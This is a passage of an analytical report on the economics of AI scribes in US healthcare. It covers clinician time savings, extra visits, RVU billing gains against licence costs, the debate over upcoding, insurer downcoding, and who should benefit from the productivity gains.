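The evidence that AI scribes let clinicians go home earlier is weak. After-hours work barely changed in the *JAMA* study, and the drop in the UW Health trial depended on a few very long days. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians may welcome spending less time on notes and more on other work in the EHR, even if they are at the computer for almost as long.

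The small rise in visits could also use up the saved time. The average adopter has 28.2 visits a week, which fill about 14 scheduled hours if appointments last half an hour. Saving 13.4 minutes in the EHR per eight hours therefore frees about 24 minutes a week. Each extra visit takes 30 minutes, plus about 25 minutes in the EHR at the rate adopters logged once they had a scribe, so the 0.49 extra visits a week would take about 27 minutes. This is a rough estimate, since some of those visits may have filled gaps when the clinician was in clinic anyway.

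Saving more time did not reliably lead to more visits, as the results for particular groups show.

| Group | Less EHR time per 8 scheduled hours | Extra visits a week (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 25.0 minutes | 0.18 (0.47 fewer to 0.83 more) |
| Medical specialties | 9.9 minutes | 0.67 (0.29 to 1.05) |
| Women | 19.0 minutes | 0.48 (0.08 to 0.88) |
| Men | 5.9 minutes | 0.51 (0.04 to 0.98) |
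| Attending physicians and fellows | 8.2 minutes | 0.24 (0.09 fewer to 0.57 more) |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 39.3 minutes | 1.94 (0.95 to 2.94) |

Primary care clinicians saved more time than medical specialists but did not clearly see more patients. They already had 36 visits a week, compared with 25 for the specialists, so they may have had fewer openings to fill. Saving a minute after each visit also doesn't create a free appointment. One clinician quoted in *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* said AI "didn't make it any easier to see more patients".

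### RVUs and visit levels

US payers measure physicians' billable work in relative value units (RVUs). Each billing code has an RVU value, which the payer multiplies by a dollar rate to calculate the payment. For an office visit, the code depends on whether the patient is new to the practice and on the level of the visit, from 1 to 5 for established patients.

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* explains that since 2021 a visit's billing level has depended less on the patient's history and the physical examination, and more on the physician's decisions or time. A longer history should therefore no longer raise the level by itself, but recording a second condition the physician dealt with still can.

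### The San Francisco study

Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, studied 1,565 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), between January 2023 and April 2025, 698 of whom adopted a scribe. The researchers used difference-in-differences and adjusted for factors including the patients' other illnesses, their insurers and the length of visits.

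Adopters billed 1.81 more RVUs a week than non-adopters (0.86 to 2.75) and saw 0.80 more patients (0.05 to 1.56). UCSF gives these as increases of 5.8% and 2.8%. Because the percentage increase in RVUs was about twice that in visits, extra patients cannot explain the whole gain. UCSF's percentages imply a baseline of about 31 RVUs and 29 visits a week, or 1.1 RVUs a visit. At that rate, 0.80 extra visits would add 0.87 RVUs, slightly less than half the gain. The rest would come from billing more per visit, which fits the study's separate finding of 0.04 more RVUs per visit. The split between extra visits and higher billing per visit is uncertain, because the data are compatible with almost no increase in visits.

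The share of claims denied did not change, which UCSF takes as a sign that the notes met insurers' standards. However, the data end in April 2025, before some large insurers began paying for many high-level visits at lower-level rates.

Holmgren and colleagues converted the extra RVUs into dollars at Medicare's 2025 rate, which their figures put at about $32.34 per RVU:

1.81 RVUs × 52 weeks × $32.34 = $3,044 a year

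A physician who works 46 weeks would bring in about $2,690. Private insurers generally pay more than Medicare, so actual revenue could be higher.

### What a licence costs

The *JAMA* study's estimate of $167 a month per adopter ($87 to $248) comes to about $2,000 a year. Rotenstein and colleagues multiplied the number of visits each clinician billed at each level by Medicare's rates. Their estimate covers nurse practitioners and residents as well as physicians, but leaves out procedures. The UCSF estimate covers all the RVUs that attending physicians billed at outpatient visits. The two studies overlap, since UCSF supplied 552 of the 1,809 adopters in the *JAMA* study.

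A researcher interviewed by NIHCM, a non-profit foundation for healthcare research, said a scribe costs $300–500 per user per month. The table compares this cost with the revenue estimates.

| | Per clinician per month |
|---|---|
| Licence | $300–500 |
| Extra revenue, *JAMA* study | $167 |
| Extra revenue, UCSF study | $254 |
| Extra revenue, one customer of the scribe vendor Suki | $1,004 |

At Medicare rates, a physician would need to bill between 2.1 and 3.6 more RVUs a week to pay for the licence, while the average gain at UCSF was 1.81. Health systems also have to pay for training and technical support. But the average gain in either study would cover a scribe that costs around $100 a month, close to Nabla's starting price.

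The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) takes the $1,004 figure from a report on Suki's customers by the research firm KLAS. After that health system began using the scribe, its level 4 visits by established patients rose by 7% and its level 5 visits by 5%. The $1,004 is four times the UCSF estimate, but a vendor has a strong incentive to publicise its most successful customers, and a before-and-after comparison would also include any increase that had already begun.

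### Better records or inflated coding

Suppose a man with diabetes sees his doctor about a cough. Before the doctor had a scribe, the practice would have billed the visit at level 3, and now it bills level 4. There are three possible explanations, and the insurer receives the same code under each. The doctor may have used the saved time to adjust the man's diabetes drugs, so the man got more care. Or the doctor may always have adjusted them at such visits but written only about the cough, so the bill now includes work that used to go unrecorded. Or the man may have mentioned his diabetes in passing and the software listed it as a problem the doctor had managed, which would be inflated coding, or upcoding.

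Health systems argue that physicians used to bill too little. In Advisory Board's *AI scribes can save providers time, but are the costs worth it?*, Bobby DuPre, a medical informatics executive at the health system FMOL Health, says burned-out clinicians often document only enough to justify level 3 billing. A scribe records the rest of what they did and often suggests codes they would have left out.

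Riverside Health in Virginia is a likely example of higher billing per visit. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, cite an Abridge blog post reporting that Riverside's physicians billed 11% more RVUs for their own work with the scribe and documented 14% more of the diagnoses that raise payments for sicker patients. Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes* reports that scribes have not led to more visits at Riverside. If both accounts are right, the extra RVUs came from higher billing for each visit, but neither account shows whether the extra coding was justified.

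Trilliant Health, a healthcare data company, examined claims from six large health systems that had announced scribe programmes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at level 4 or 5 rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and by 12 to 20 points for new patients. Much of this increase would probably have happened without scribes. The period began years before most physicians had one, and it includes the 2021 rule change. The analysis had no comparison group, and coding levels also rose nationally. In physician offices across the country, level 4 visits alone went from 38.5% to 45.0% of established patients' visits between 2018 and 2023.

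Trilliant Health considers fraud unlikely because it would require a conspiracy between vendors or between physicians at unrelated health systems. That is a reasonable argument against deliberate fraud, but coding can become inflated without a conspiracy. If several health systems buy software that suggests slightly generous codes, and busy physicians accept them, billing will rise at all of them.

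### The insurers' evidence

In March 2026, insurers published their own analysis, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), which examined hospital claims from Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers between April 2022 and March 2025. The share of admissions coded as complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8% at the 10% of hospitals where coding grew fastest, and from 51.2% to 55.4% at the other hospitals.

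The most detailed example is anaemia from blood loss after childbirth. Hospitals with the largest increases went from coding it in 4.0% of maternity admissions to 12.3%, while blood transfusions rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. Part of the increase could be better record-keeping, since these hospitals started at about half the rate of the others (7.9%), and doctors can treat milder anaemia without a transfusion. But they ended well above the others' 8.2%. When one insurer audited maternity cases at a hospital system with unusually fast growth, fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria for the diagnosis.

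This is good evidence that some hospitals inflated their coding, but poor evidence about scribes. Wennberg and colleagues point out that the increase coincided with the spread of AI, including separate software that searches hospital records for billable diagnoses, but they did not compare hospitals with and without scribes. Scribes in outpatient clinics also have little to do with how hospitals code births.

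By one estimate, coding accounted for about a fifth of the 9% rise in inpatient costs per member between 2023 and 2024, or 1.8 percentage points. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Care Costs* puts the national effect at about $2.3 billion, of which at least $1.67 billion was outpatient spending. It says only that this spending "may be tied to" AI-enabled coding. *Payer study* (2026), from HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers, cites a provider-side expert who attributes the increase to more accurate records.

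Hospitals have a different explanation. The AHA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the claims about AI "unsubstantiated" and points to an ageing population, more chronic disease and changes in coding rules. It also cites a rise of about 5% between 2019 and 2024 in hospitals' case-mix index, a measure of how sick their patients are. But hospitals calculate that index from the codes they bill, so more intensive coding would raise it even if patients were no sicker. Ageing is also too gradual to explain a 13-point rise in three years at one group of hospitals.

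Spending can rise even if every code is accurate. Insurers set their prices and premiums at a time when many physicians left things out of their notes, so complete notes raise the total bill without any change in care. Peterson made this argument after a January 2026 workshop with health systems, insurers and technology companies, and concluded that AI is already increasing the intensity of billing. Caroline Pearson, who runs the institute, told Axios that insurers and providers at the workshop agreed on this. She added that good data for 2025 were not yet available.

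The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, calls the overall effect on spending uncertain in *AI for Medical Notes and Coding*, published in July 2026. Trilliant Health suggests that auditors could check individual bills against recordings of the visits, but the GAO warns that some tools do not keep the recordings. Researchers at the University of Minnesota School of Public Health are studying how scribes affect visits, coding and total spending.

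### How insurers are responding

Since October 2025, the insurer Cigna has automatically paid many level 4 and 5 claims one level lower unless the records clearly support the higher one, according to Dai, Kvedar and Polsky. This practice is called downcoding. Advisory Board puts the average difference at $50 a visit. At that rate, downcoding five of a physician's roughly 120 monthly visits would cancel out the whole UCSF gain.

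The AHA objects that insurers often downcode without looking at the medical record, which leaves hospitals to appeal. It also accuses insurers of wanting it "both ways". The government pays private plans that cover Medicare patients more when their members have more recorded diagnoses, so these insurers can also profit from fuller notes. Peterson reports that several insurers have paused or withdrawn their downcoding policies after opposition from providers and state regulators. Legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict using AI to downcode.

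If an insurer lowers its rates for everyone because average billing has gone up, physicians who never had a scribe, such as those in a small rural practice, could lose income without having gained any. Polsky, a health economist at Johns Hopkins University, told Advisory Board that "the haves, not the have-nots" are adopting these tools. Participants in the Peterson workshop generally favoured changing prices to offset the increase in billing. One option is to lower the RVUs for services that AI has made quicker, which would pass some of the savings on to payers.

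Until prices change, patients pay part of the cost. Patients who owe a percentage of the bill pay more for a level 4 visit than for a level 3 visit, and employers and workers pay higher premiums as insurers' spending rises.

### How the work grows back

Clinicians can also lose the saved time when their other work increases. Garewal notes that patients sent 153% more messages to their clinicians in 2025 than in 2020. The figure comes from a *JAMA* study by NYU Langone researchers, published on 22 June 2026, which used Epic records from more than 2,000 hospitals and 47,000 clinics. Messages rose from 0.99 to 2.50 per active patient per year, according to AJMC (2026). Office visits also rose, by 17%, so messages do not seem to have replaced them.

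For a family doctor with 1,500 patients who answers half of their messages, the increase would mean about 22 more messages a week. At two minutes each, they would take 44 minutes, about three-quarters of the 59 minutes a week that a scribe might save a physician with 35 clinic hours. Scribes did not cause this growth, most of which came before they were common, but because of it a physician can save time on notes and still have a longer day than in 2020. An editorial published with the study urges health systems to set aside working hours for messages, according to AONL's *Patient portal messages climb, altering care delivery*.

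Employers could take the saved time more directly by raising visit targets. None of the health systems in the *JAMA* study required extra visits in return for a scribe, nor did UCSF in its own study. The results therefore show what clinicians do when extra visits are optional, and can't be used to predict how higher targets would affect workload or burnout.

For a physician with 35 clinic hours and half-hour appointments, one extra visit a week, including its EHR work, would take nearly all of the 59 minutes saved. An extra visit on each of five clinic days would take about 4.6 hours, leaving the physician with over three and a half hours more work a week than before the scribe.

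Some physicians already report this pressure. In a Doximity (2026) survey published on 25 August, a fifth said they faced higher productivity expectations because of AI, and 42% worried that they would in future, according to Healthcare Dive. *The uneasy truce between physicians and AI in 2026* (Becker's ASC Review) gives the first figure as 23% for women and 18% for men. The question covered AI in general, and an expectation is not necessarily a formal target, so it is unclear how many physicians had to see more patients because of a scribe.

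### Who should benefit

Doximity also asked who should gain if AI lets physicians do more clinical work in the same time. Forty-four percent of respondents said physicians should be the main beneficiaries, 17% preferred lower costs for patients, and 20% wanted the gains to be shared. Advisory Board (2026) reports that 50% of primary care physicians chose physicians, compared with 40% of non-surgical specialists.

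Physicians were less sure how they should be paid for a service that AI makes much quicker. While 43% said their pay for it should stay the same, 36% said it should change. Keeping it the same would let a physician earn more per hour and would conflict with the proposal to lower RVUs for quicker services. About a quarter (23%) expected AI to increase their own pay within a year.

How much a physician gains from a scribe depends partly on their contract. In 2024, 55% of US physicians received at least some pay based on productivity, according to the AMA's *How much of your physician compensation will come from salary?*. Physicians who earn a set amount per RVU automatically share in higher billing. Those on a fixed salary do not, so they benefit through a lighter workload, if their employer doesn't change their schedule.

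Employers have a reasonable claim to some of the gain. They pay for the licences, which cost more than they bring in, according to the average estimates. Nearly 40% of hospitals lost money on their operations in 2023, according to the Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025). The country also faces a growing shortage of physicians, and more appointments would help patients who are waiting for one. Mac Boyter of KLAS told Advisory Board that health system executives are glad their clinicians love scribes but "need to see the money".

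In a May 2026 poll of 257 medical practice leaders, 46% said AI tools had made their clinicians more productive over the past two years, and 27% reported no gain, according to Harrop. Some of those who reported no gain said AI had reduced documentation time and burnout but had not led to more visits.

Harrop argues that a better working day can justify the cost by itself if it helps a practice recruit and keep clinicians. At $400 a month each, scribes for 50 physicians cost $240,000 a year. Under the UCSF estimate, the practice would recover about $152,000 of that. It would break even if the scribes also prevented enough resignations to save the other $88,000. An employer that relies on that saving has a financial reason not to raise visit targets, because a heavier schedule could lead physicians to leave.
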